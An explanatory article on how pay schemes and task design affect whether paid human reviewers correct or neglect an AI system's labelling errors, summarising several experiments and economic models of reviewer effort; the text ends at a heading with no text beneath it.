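# How pay affects whether people correct or neglect an AI system's errors when they review its labels

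## What does reviewing an AI's labels involve, and how are missed errors counted?

In human-in-the-loop labelling, an AI system proposes a label for each item, and a paid *reviewer* checks it. The proposed label is a *pre-annotation*. The items may be photographs, quotations from interviews or tables in company reports. The label records what the employer wants to know about each item, such as what a photograph shows, which theme a speaker raises or how much carbon dioxide a company emitted. Developers use labelled data to train and test AI systems, and social scientists use it to count how often something occurs in a body of text.

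Employers choose this arrangement because they expect checking to cost less than labelling from scratch and reviewers to catch the AI's errors. Reviewers' pay may or may not depend on how well they check. Testing whether bonuses and penalties lead them to find more errors requires a measure of the errors they miss. The share of correct labels at the end of the job is a poor measure of this, although it is the obvious one to use.

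### From a proposed label to a dataset

The reviewer receives a batch of items that an AI system has already labelled, along with written rules for labelling them. The reviewer compares each item with the AI's label, called a pre-annotation. Some jobs only require the reviewer to say whether the label is right, while others also require the reviewer to replace a wrong label with a better one. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, calls judging a label "label verification" and changing it "label adjustment" in its announcement *Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth Adds Built-in Workflows for the Verification and Adjustment* (2019). Ground Truth, a commercial labelling service, no longer takes new customers, according to AWS's *Label verification and adjustment*, but the workflow is common elsewhere. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) mentions uses from self-driving cars to the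 detection of misinformation.

A single check can be very brief. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with 2,784 people, reviewers saw a table from a company's report, a sentence giving the company's emissions for one year "according to the AI", and the question "Is this correct?" Clicking "Correct" completed the check. In some versions of the task, reviewers who clicked "Incorrect" also had to find the right figure and type it in.

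After review, the label enters the dataset, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer studied the table or glanced at it. If the reviewer missed an error in training data, the next model learns from a wrong answer. In test data, the wrong answer becomes part of the answer key, so a model that makes the same mistake gets credit for it.

### Four outcomes and three rates

The employer wants the reviewer to accept right pre-annotations and change wrong ones. *Undercorrection* means accepting a wrong pre-annotation, and *overcorrection* means changing a right one. In the wider literature on people and AI systems, *overreliance* means following a system's answer when it is wrong, which is the behaviour behind undercorrection.

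Beck and colleagues turn the outcomes into rates, dividing each kind of mistake by the number of occasions for making it:

- Undercorrection rate = wrong pre-annotations accepted ÷ all wrong pre-annotations
- Overcorrection rate = right pre-annotations changed ÷ all right pre-annotations
- Accuracy = (right pre-annotations accepted + wrong pre-annotations changed) ÷ all pre-annotations

Reviewers who have to supply a replacement may notice an error but put another wrong answer in its place. These formulas count that as a success because the reviewer rejected the wrong label, even though the dataset still contains an error. The example below assumes that every replacement for a wrong label is correct.

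Suppose an AI system labels 1,000 items and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewer A changes nothing. Reviewer B fixes 60 of the errors but also changes 60 correct labels to wrong ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 900 | 840 |
| Wrong labels fixed | 0 | 60 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 100 | 40 |
| Right labels spoiled | 0 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Undercorrection rate | 100% | 40% |
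| Overcorrection rate | 0% | 6.7% |

An employer who looks only at accuracy cannot tell these two people apart, so any bonus for accuracy would be the same for both, even though A could have reached that accuracy without reading any items.

Because wrong labels are rare, a given rate of overcorrection lowers accuracy more than the same rate of undercorrection. Accuracy after review is 1 − *eU* − (1 − *e*)*O*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *U* is the undercorrection rate and *O* is the overcorrection rate. If *e* is 10%, one percentage point of overcorrection lowers accuracy nine times as much as one point of undercorrection, because there are nine times as many right labels as wrong ones. Review improves the data only if reviewers fix more labels than they spoil, which means *e*(1 − *U*) must be larger than (1 − *e*)*O*. This is harder when the AI is more accurate. If only 2% of the pre-annotations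 are wrong, a reviewer who changes nothing reaches 98% accuracy, and one who fixes 60% of the errors must spoil fewer than about 1.2% of the right labels to beat that.

B's dataset is no more accurate than A's, so whether B is the better reviewer depends on what the data are for. If the datasets are used to test the AI, it scores 100% against A's labels, which are the AI's own, and 88% against B's, because B changed 120 of the 1,000 labels. The AI's true accuracy is 90%. A's neglect hides the AI's errors, while B's mix of good and bad changes happens to give a nearly correct estimate.

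Hiring more reviewers and checking whether they agree does not solve the problem, because five people who work as A does would agree perfectly. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators may overstate quality when all of them have seen the same pre-annotations. They cite earlier work in which the errors left after such review were more systematic than the errors people make unaided. Calculating undercorrection requires knowing which pre-annotations are wrong. Nobody knows this in an ordinary job, so employers who want the figure mix in some items whose answers they already know (*gold items*).

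### How reviewers earn their money

Much of this work is done on crowdwork platforms, websites where employers post short tasks. Prolific, which many of the recent experiments use, pays a *flat fee*. The employer sets one reward for the whole session, and Prolific pays it in full however long the participant takes. Prolific requires the reward to come to at least $8 an hour at the expected pace and recommends $12, with higher pay for data annotators. Participants who work faster therefore earn more per hour. If a session pays $4 and is expected to take twenty minutes, the expected wage is $12 an hour, but someone who finishes in ten minutes earns $24 an hour.

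A *piece rate* pays a fixed sum per item or small task. This was the usual arrangement on Mechanical Turk. Amazon launched the platform in 2005 and, according to its *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), closed it on September 30, 2026. Workers typically earned a few cents per task, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Under a piece rate, as under a flat fee, reviewers lose no pay for a missed error unless the employer finds it and acts on it.

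An *accuracy bonus* is extra pay that depends on how many final answers are correct, whoever produced them. It may be a small sum for each correct answer or a prize for the best performers. On Prolific, the base reward must meet the minimum without counting any bonus. Prolific warns researchers that performance bonuses may make participants nervous about being paid and "lead to cheating", but it offers no evidence for this. A *penalty* deducts money for errors. Prolific pays the full base reward for every approved session, so a penalty there can only reduce the bonus.

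Employers can also refuse to pay at all. Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows them to reject work from people who fail attention checks, clearly make no effort, or finish exceptionally fast, which it defines as three standard deviations below the mean time. Missing an accuracy threshold is not a valid ground, so an employer who discovers that a reviewer missed most of the AI's errors may discard the labels but must still pay for them unless one of the other grounds applies. Prolific also limits the number of rejections in each study, because a rejection lowers a participant's score and may shut them out of later work.

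Mechanical Turk gave employers more power over payment, since workers received nothing until the employer approved the task or a deadline passed. AWS's *Approving and rejecting work* advised employers to reject only work that showed no effort, and noted that most workers guarded their approval rating zealously. Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group, reported that mass rejections had left some people with ratings too low to qualify for any work. A worker could lose far more from a rejection than the few cents the task would have paid. This gave workers a strong motive to avoid looking careless, but not necessarily to find errors.

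### What review does to labels when pay stays the same

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) examines how people treat pre-annotations when pay is constant. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Their 410 annotators, hired through Prolific and paid a flat $12 an hour, produced over 7,000 annotations. In the main part of the study, people read 200 quotations from New Yorkers talking about the pandemic and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of the vaccine or support from a community organisation. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw only the quotations. Other groups also saw the themes that GPT-4 had picked, shown as a plain list, a list that named AI as the source, or highlights already in place on the answer options. The researchers repeated parts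 of the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

Suggestions did not make people faster, as the researchers had predicted they would. The New York control group spent an average of 54 seconds on each quotation, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for the groups with suggestions from GPT-4 and 91 seconds for the group with suggestions from Llama. Only the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the difference and could also hide some time saved on the labelling itself. People who saw suggestions for the New York material reported more confidence in their answers, but they did no better on the questions that tested whether they had understood the task.

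The labels changed a great deal when annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With them, the majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on the display. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five people ticked rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted them in advance. One theme, basing health decisions on data, went from 4 quotations to 19 when people saw the plain list, and so went from the rarest motive of its kind to one of the more common ones.

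Schroeder and colleagues then used people's labels as an answer key and graded the models against it. They used F1, a common score for this kind of task, which combines *precision*, the share of the model's labels that match the key, with *recall*, the share of the key's labels that the model found. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a perfect score is 1 and a low value of either part lowers the result. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unassisted people and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison. The models' labels were identical in both calculations, so the scores rose only because the answer key was closer to those labels.

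These figures do not measure neglect. The themes are matters of judgment, and even unassisted annotators agreed with one another only to a low or medium degree. Nobody can say how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so the study yields no undercorrection rate. Some annotators may have ticked a suggested theme because it drew their attention to something they had overlooked. The researchers also did not vary the pay, and they leave open whether people under other payment schemes would approve suggestions more quickly.

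Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, did have true answers to compare with, though their task was forecasting, not labelling. Participants in Switzerland, many of them students, read short profiles of American high-school pupils and estimated each pupil's percentile rank in a mathematics test. They started from a recommendation by a statistical model or another person. Of the 292 participants, 108 had to submit the recommendation as it was and 184 could change it. The recommended figure was already in the answer box, so keeping it took no effort.

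Participants changed 63% of the recommendations and, on average, made the results slightly worse. Their final forecasts were off by 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not change anything. The researchers classed the worst quarter of the recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the large errors. The four-point gap is small, but it matters more for the idea of a human safeguard that participants did not correct larger errors more.

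Lack of information, as well as inattention, could explain the missed errors. Participants had the same facts about each pupil as the model and received no feedback, so they had little to help them pick out a pupil who did far better than the profile suggested. A reviewer who has the photograph or the emissions table on the screen can often spot a wrong label more easily. Every participant received 5 Swiss francs for taking part and could earn up to 15 more if one forecast, drawn at random, came close to the truth. Sele and Chugunova had no group without this bonus, so we cannot tell from their results whether it made people more careful or only more likely to adjust the forecasts.

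## Why might a paid reviewer leave an AI's error in place?

Unlike Sele and Chugunova's forecasters, many reviewers have the evidence they need to spot an error. They may still accept a wrong label, because checking it takes time and attention while accepting it takes one click. Whether checking is worth the effort depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much a right answer pays.

Researchers have put this reasoning into a short algebraic model, which implies that employers must pay a larger bonus to keep people checking as the AI improves. In experiments with recruiters and fact-checkers, people put in less effort when the AI was good or its answer seemed certain, which supports part of this account. But the fact-checkers also overruled the AI too often, and the effort of checking can't explain that.

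### When accepting pays better than thinking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who sees an AI's answer and then either accepts it or solves the item alone. Their model, which builds on earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, uses five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
- P_H is the probability that the person's own answer is right, if they solve the item.
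- γ (gamma) is the reward for a right final answer.
- β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the *effort cost*, meaning the time and mental work of solving the item, expressed as the money that would just compensate for it.

Someone who accepts the AI's answer can expect to earn P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. Someone who solves the item can expect P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ, because they bear the effort cost whether or not their answer turns out to be right. Accepting is at least as good as solving when the first sum is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

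P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If effort didn't matter to people, the last term would be zero and they would accept the AI's answer whenever the AI was at least as accurate as they were, which is also what an employer who wants accurate answers would want. When effort does matter, people also accept answers from an AI that is less accurate than they are, as long as the gap in accuracy is no larger than λ/(γ + β).

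Holstein and colleagues paid 6p for a right answer in the baseline condition of their experiment. At that reward, with no penalty for a wrong answer, a person who is right 80% of the time and values the effort of solving an item at 1p does better by accepting the AI's answer if the AI is right more than about 63% of the time (80% minus one sixth). If the AI is right 65% of the time, accepting its answer earns 3.9p on average, while solving the item earns 4.8p, or 3.8p after subtracting the effort. The person therefore accepts, and the employer loses 15 percentage points of accuracy. Doubling the reward to 12p raises the threshold to about 72%, and a reward of 60p raises it to about 78%, but no reward raises it all the way to the person's own accuracy of 80%.

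An effort cost of one penny is low. At the $12 an hour that Prolific recommends, one cent pays for three seconds of work, so half a minute spent reading a table is worth ten cents. With a reward of 6p and an effort cost of 5p, the person in the example would do better to accept an AI's answers even if they were always wrong, because solving the item would bring in 4.8p and take 5p worth of effort.

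Reward and penalty enter the formula only as a sum, so a reward of 6p combined with a penalty of 6p should have the same effect on this choice as a reward of 12p alone. Under a flat fee both are zero, so any effort is a loss and the reviewer should accept everything. However, Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, who earned a flat fee, still turned down some of GPT-4's suggestions.

A calculation based only on pay can predict too little checking, perhaps partly because it leaves out pride, conscience and the fear of a rejected submission. A reviewer who likes to be right gains more than the reward from a right answer, and one who enjoys the task minds the effort less. The calculation could include such motives if anyone could measure them.

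The model also assumes that people know how accurate both they and the AI are on the item in front of them. Holstein and colleagues have the AI report a calibrated confidence, which means that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Many labelling interfaces show only the AI's label, and reviewers who get no feedback have little basis for judging their own accuracy either.

The model also assumes that people decide whether to solve an item before they look at it, and that those who solve it submit their own answer and make no further use of the AI's. In practice, a reviewer can compare the AI's figure with the table and may quickly notice that it comes from the wrong row. This difference matters most when the AI is more accurate than the person. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the person working alone is right 80% of the time, the model's rule is to accept every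 AI answer, however high the reward. The undercorrection rate would be 100%, but the data would still be more accurate than if the person had solved every item. Human review of a good AI only makes sense if people can improve its labels by checking them, and modeling that requires a slightly different calculation.

### The better the AI, the larger the bonus

Suppose the AI's label is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer who accepts it without looking submits a correct label with probability 1 − *p*. Checking takes effort that the reviewer values at *c* and catches an error with probability *q*, which raises the chance of a correct label to 1 − *p* + *pq*. If the employer pays a bonus for each correct final label, checking increases the reviewer's expected earnings by *pq* times the bonus, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least *c*/(*pq*). This is the accept-or-solve rule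 again, with 1 − *p* in place of P_AI and 1 − *p* + *pq* in place of P_H.

The error rate is in the denominator, so the bonus needed grows as errors become rarer. The table below is for a hypothetical check that takes one cent's worth of effort and catches 80% of errors.

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus per right label | Bonuses for 1,000 items if the reviewer checks | Bonuses for 1,000 items if the reviewer never checks | Errors caught by checking |
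|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 cents | $122.50 | $112.50 | 80 |
| 5% | 25 cents | $247.50 | $237.50 | 40 |
| 2% | 62.5 cents | $622.50 | $612.50 | 16 |
| 1% | $1.25 | $1,247.50 | $1,237.50 | 8 |

Checking a thousand items always takes $10 worth of effort and earns the reviewer $10 more in bonuses. The employer pays the rest of the bonuses for labels that the AI got right by itself. At an error rate of 1%, the employer pays almost $1,250 to have eight errors corrected.

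Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in a 2025 working paper and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research, a rational firm might delay adopting a better AI, give up human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people attentive. All three may be cheaper than paying for careful review, even when a careful reviewer and a good AI together would produce the best results.

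The reviewer receives the money that the employer loses in this way. Economists call pay beyond what compensates for the work a *rent*. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find the same mechanism in a model of investment projects. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker does nothing, so the employer must offer a larger reward to make effort worthwhile.

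Grading only some of the labels does not make the bonuses cheaper. If the employer has the right answers for one item in twenty and pays bonuses only on those gold items, a reviewer who catches an error has a one-in-twenty chance of being paid for it. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus for catching an error on a gold item would then have to be $25, and the employer's expected cost would stay the same.

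The calculation so far also assumes that people who check never change a correct label to a wrong one. If they do so at an overcorrection rate of *O*, the gain from checking falls from *pq* to *pq* − (1 − *p*)*O*. With *O* at 1% and an AI error rate of 10%, the smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile rises from 12.5 to about 14 cents. At a 1% error rate, the gain is negative, so no bonus for correct labels could make checking worthwhile.

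In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) ask whether a different bonus design could avoid the problem. In their model, reviewers choose how much effort to make, and more effort catches more errors but is more burdensome. The employer sees which final labels are right but cannot see the effort. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in a straight line with the number of right labels, the expected payment needed to sustain effort must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. They then consider any payment that depends only on which final labels are right and never falls when an additional label is right. This includes prizes for reaching a certain accuracy, random spot checks and bonuses for agreeing with other reviewers. If reviewers value each extra dollar equally, the expected payment must still grow at least in proportion to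 the logarithm of 1/*p*. This growth is much slower, since 1/*p* rises tenfold when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while its logarithm only doubles. But both grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero, a result Yin and colleagues call *incentive collapse*.

Their result concerns what happens as errors become very rare, and employers have more options at ordinary error rates than the table suggests. The proof also holds one pay rule fixed while the error rate varies, so it does not establish the least an employer could pay by designing the bonus around a known error rate. One option is a single prize for a batch of 40 items without a mistake. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who never checks has a 67% chance of a perfect batch, and one who checks everything has a 92% chance. Since checking 40 items takes 40 cents of effort, a prize of about $1.58 makes checking worthwhile.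 Bonuses of $1.25 per right label would cost the employer close to $50 for the same batch. The paradox remains, because the prize would have to be about $12.80 at an error rate of 0.1%. The employer also needs the right answers to all 40 items to award the prize, and reviewers who suspect that they have already made a mistake have little reason to go on checking.

Employers save even more if they know where the errors are likely to be. Imagine an AI that gets 10 labels in 1,000 wrong, with all 10 among 100 items it marks as doubtful. The error rate among those items is 10%, so a bonus of 12.5 cents is enough there, and the employer pays about $12 instead of about $1,250. The Wharton summary likewise recommends an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over one that is equally reliable at everything. Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant wrong labels among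 the real ones and pay reviewers for catching them.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The theory implies that people will try less hard when their AI is better. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications. They judged the applicants' mathematical ability, according to a book by Ethan Mollick quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare the judgments with real scores. Some recruiters worked without AI, and others received recommendations from an AI whose quality varied at random. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, reports that the AI was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate and that recruiters knew which kind they had.

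Recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent more time on the applications than those with the higher-quality AI and were less likely to pick the recommended candidate automatically. They also judged the applications more accurately, and they improved over time. More experienced recruiters accounted for these effects, according to the abstract of *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

Under the accept-or-solve rule, people can do worse with a better AI without being lazy or careless, which is how Mollick describes the recruiters with the good AI. Take someone who is right 88% of the time when working alone, and who will accept the answers of an AI up to 5 points worse because the reward for being more accurate doesn't justify the effort. They ignore an AI that is right 75% of the time and achieve 88%. Given an AI that is right 85% of the time, they accept its answers and achieve 85%. The better AI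 lowers their accuracy, although it also spares them the work. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) uses a more general model and reaches a similar conclusion, that more AI assistance can make matters worse when people choose their own effort and the AI is unreliable.

Dell'Acqua's results fit the theory's prediction about effort, but they do not establish that the recruiters were weighing effort against pay, because the experiment varied the quality of the AI and not the reward. People may also relax with a good AI out of habit or because they trust it too much, and the theory treats neither as a cause. If trust was the cause, a larger bonus might do little to make the recruiters check more carefully.

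### Fact-checkers who worked less and overruled the AI too often

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports an experiment closer to a labelling job. People recruited through Prolific judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Each screen showed the statement, an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, a link to a Google search and a slider for the participant's own estimate, which counted as a judgment of "true" if it was above 50%. The AI's estimates came from GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had calibrated them. Participants learned the right answer after each statement.

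Participants earned 35 cents for every statement they classified correctly. They also had a chance of winning $20, which rose with the accuracy of their probability estimates. In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and spent an average of 47 seconds per statement. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had copied the AI every time.

Effort followed the pattern that the economic theory predicts. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. They were also less likely to click the Google link or to report using an outside source. In a second stage, in September 2024, the researchers showed the AI's estimates for some statements and hid them for others. Showing the estimates reduced the three measures of effort by 9% to 11% on average.

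These participants often rejected the AI's answers, although people who cut their effort because they can rely on the AI should accept them. On statements to which the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than if they had always accepted the answer it considered more likely. In label-review terms, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. They did better than the AI when it was unsure. When it gave a probability of 50%, which made following it no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true.

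Agarwal and colleagues do not report an undercorrection rate, so participants may have accepted many of the AI's wrong answers as well as changing too many of its right ones.

Participants might have overruled the AI because they trusted it too little or because they trusted their own evidence too much. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how strong participants' own evidence was, using the statements for which they had hidden the AI's estimate. They then examined how participants combined that evidence with the AI's estimate when both were available. Someone who combines two independent pieces of evidence correctly gives each a weight of 1. Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6.

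These weights are exponents on the odds. Suppose half of all statements are true, the AI puts the odds that a certain statement is true at 9 to 1, and a participant finds evidence in their own search worth 3 to 1 against it. The correct odds are then 3 to 1 that the statement is true, a 75% chance. Someone who uses the participants' weights raises the AI's 9 to the power 0.8 and their own 3 to the power 1.6. The results are equal, so this person thinks the statement is as likely to be true as false, and would overrule the AI if their own evidence were any stronger.

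Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing participants' overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for removing their underuse of the AI. Participants' own reports also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The estimated gains depend on further assumptions, including that everyone combined evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. Radiologists in an earlier study made a different mistake, giving their own reading of an X-ray a weight of 0.87 and the AI's a weight of only 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

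### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

If people lower accuracy where the AI is confident and raise it where the AI is unsure, an employer can give them only the uncertain items. Agarwal and colleagues tested this policy in the second stage of their study. They used the AI's answer for every statement it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, and people judged the rest after seeing the AI's estimate. The table compares this policy with the alternatives.

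| Who decides | Share of right answers |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who do not see its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its estimates | 74.9% |

The best policy was also among the quickest for people. It took them an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting the statements nobody looked at, compared with 45 seconds when they judged every statement with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain statements made a difference of only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the gain came from dividing the statements between people and the AI, rather than having both work on the same ones.

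The theory of bonuses supports the same division of labour for a different reason. Errors are common among the items the AI is uncertain about, so a modest bonus is enough to make people check them. Errors are rare where the AI is confident, so a bonus large enough to get those items checked would be very expensive. Dividing the work this way leaves in place every error that the AI makes with confidence. An employer who wants labels that are accurate on average may accept this, but it won't work for someone who needs to find the confident errors, because nobody will be checking for them.

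Better AI leaves people less to do. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the policy would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, by combining its answers with their earlier measurements of how people respond to an AI's estimates. The model alone, with web search, was right on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would pass 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would improve accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. If people judged every statement with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83%. These predictions assume that people would respond to a much better AI as they did to GPT-4o.

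### What overconfidence does to the economic account

Agarwal and colleagues' results are compatible with the idea that people weigh effort against reward, but show that people may misjudge P_H, their chance of being right. The accept-or-solve rule uses the real chance, but people can only act on the chance they believe they have. If they overrate themselves, they solve items they should leave to the AI and reject answers they should accept. The effort of solving pushes them the other way, towards accepting too much.

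Overconfidence may even explain why the fact-checkers worked as hard as they did. On statements where the AI gave a probability of 50%, their efforts made them right 12 percentage points more often than a coin toss. At 35 cents per right answer, that improvement was worth 4.2 cents, or about 13 seconds of work at $12 an hour, but they spent far longer. The comparison is rough, because some of the time went on reading the statement and moving the slider, and the chance of winning $20 added to the reward. But a person who expected a search to make them right 90% of the time would have valued it at 14 cents, or 42 seconds of work. Conscience and curiosity could also explain the extra effort.

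The consequences for pay are more serious, because a bonus changes the reward without changing how accurate people think they are. A reviewer might be right 70% of the time but believe the figure is 85%, while the AI is right 80% of the time. With a reward of 6p per right answer and an effort cost of 1p per item, this reviewer accepts the labels of any AI that is right at least 68% of the time, so the final labels are 80% accurate. If the employer raises the reward to 30p, the threshold rises to about 82%. The reviewer then solves every item, believing they will do better than the AI, and accuracy falls to 70% even though the employer pays five times as much per right answer.

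How often this happens in ordinary labelling is unclear. Agarwal and colleagues paid everyone at the same rate, so they could not observe how a different bonus would have changed the balance between neglect and overconfidence. Their 35 cents was also far more than the few cents a typical Mechanical Turk task paid. When less money is at stake, effort matters more, and reviewers who overrate themselves may still find it easier to click "Correct".

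## Do accuracy bonuses make reviewers fix more AI errors?

Accuracy bonuses have so far done little to make people fix an AI's errors. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, which is the closest to ordinary label review, a bonus had no meaningful effect. In another experiment, a bonus worth an hour's pay may have helped people judge difficult items when they worked alone, but it did not stop them from following an AI's wrong judgments. Bonuses have worked slightly better when people label without AI.

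Bonuses may still lead reviewers to fix more errors under other conditions. Most of these bonuses paid very little for each extra minute of checking, and some errors required knowledge that most reviewers lacked.

### Bonuses for labelling without AI

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared the effects of pay and instructions on 307 annotators who labelled images. They gave each annotator clear rules, incomplete rules or only a general standard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, for example, while a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, because drivers must judge what counts as excessive. Within each group, everyone received £4.50 and some could earn a further £3 for accuracy.

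Annotators with the bonus were 3% more accurate than those without it, while annotators with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with a standard. The group with both clear rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%, but also the slowest. It took 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the group with a standard and no bonus. The bonus could add two-thirds to an annotator's pay, but it improved accuracy only about a fifth as much as clear rules did. Laux and colleagues conclude that rules raised accuracy at a lower labour cost.

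A bonus can improve the labels only if working harder leads to better answers. Annotators who don't know what counts as the right label won't find out by looking at the image longer. This may partly explain why earlier studies of crowdwork disagree. Beck and colleagues cite one study in which bonuses increased engagement, two in which bonuses made no difference, and research suggesting that the effect of pay depends on the task.

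A bonus could have even less effect on people who review an AI's labels, because extra effort can improve their accuracy only on the items the AI got wrong.

### Checking an AI's emissions figures

Beck and colleagues tested a bonus in this setting, giving each reviewer ten emissions figures to check. The researchers prepared the figures themselves so they could choose which ones would be wrong, and presented them as an AI's. They imitated mistakes that language models had made with emissions tables. Some figures came from the wrong year or the wrong scope (a category of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from the electricity it buys). Others contained a wrong digit or broke a rule about which figures to count.

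The experiment varied three features of the job. Each had two versions, and the researchers assigned reviewers at random to one of the eight combinations:

- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, to test whether early impressions of the AI would last.
- Reviewers who flagged a figure as wrong either had to type in the right one or could simply move on.
- Half the reviewers learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75. The others heard nothing about a bonus. Everyone earned £1.95 for the task.

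The last seven figures were the same for everyone, four of them wrong and three right. Beck and colleagues measured performance on only these seven. They had predicted that the bonus would discourage shortcuts and raise accuracy.

| Feature of the job | Accuracy | Undercorrection | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the top 10% | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | Slightly higher, but too little to matter |
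| Typing the right figure required | 68%, compared with 66% when not required | Higher | Lower |
| First three figures wrong | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | Slightly higher, possibly by chance |

Reviewers who could win the bonus flagged slightly more figures, including correct ones, but they were no more accurate. The bonus still had no statistically significant effect on any measure after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task. Allowing each of the three features' effects to depend on the others did not meaningfully change the results either, so there was no sign that the bonus made up for the burden of typing. In the *Harvard Data Science Review* version of the study, Beck and colleagues also report no meaningful effect of the bonus.

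### Why typing a figure mattered more than the prize

Reviewers who had to type the right figure flagged fewer figures. They missed more of the AI's errors but rejected fewer of its right answers. Their accuracy was two percentage points higher. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the requirement had no effect. Accuracy did not differ in the adjusted analysis.

One explanation for the missed errors is that correcting them takes effort. The accept-or-solve rule concerns the effort of working out an answer, but here only reviewers who reject the AI's figure have additional work to do. A reviewer who notices that something looks wrong can click "Correct" to avoid finding and typing the right figure. Survey researchers call this *motivated misreporting*, which means giving a false answer to avoid further work.

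The requirement may also have made people check more carefully. Someone who has to find the right figure may look at the table again and see that the AI was right. This would explain the fall in overcorrection even if no one was avoiding work. Both effects would reduce the number of flags, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Whether an employer should welcome fewer flags depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so for accuracy to rise by two points while reviewers missed more errors, overcorrection must have fallen by roughly five points or more. If the AI had been wrong only 10% of the time, the same changes in the two rates would have raised accuracy by about four points or more, because overcorrection lowers accuracy more when errors are rare. But reviewers would still have missed a larger share of the AI's errors. For employers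 who want to avoid this, Beck and colleagues suggest having some people flag wrong figures and others correct them, so that flagging a figure creates no extra work for the person who flags it.

The bonus influenced reviewers much less than the typing did. Reviewers had to type immediately each time they flagged a figure, while the bonus came after the job and went to only one person in ten. It was worth an average of 7.5p per reviewer. If reviewers value their time at £9 an hour, that pays for 30 seconds of work spread over ten tables. Even a reviewer who was sure to win the 75p by working harder would have earned only enough to cover an extra 30 seconds per table. Reviewers were already spending an average of about 55 seconds on each table, and they could not tell how well their competitors were doing.

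Beck and colleagues also suggest that the reviewers were already doing their best. Some sent messages saying they were interested in the work, and many spent longer on the tables than the researchers had expected. The effect of the typing requirement makes this less convincing, because it suggests that reviewers could have made more effort. They may have accepted wrong figures to avoid typing, or skipped a useful second look at the table when they didn't have to type.

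### Sceptics caught more errors

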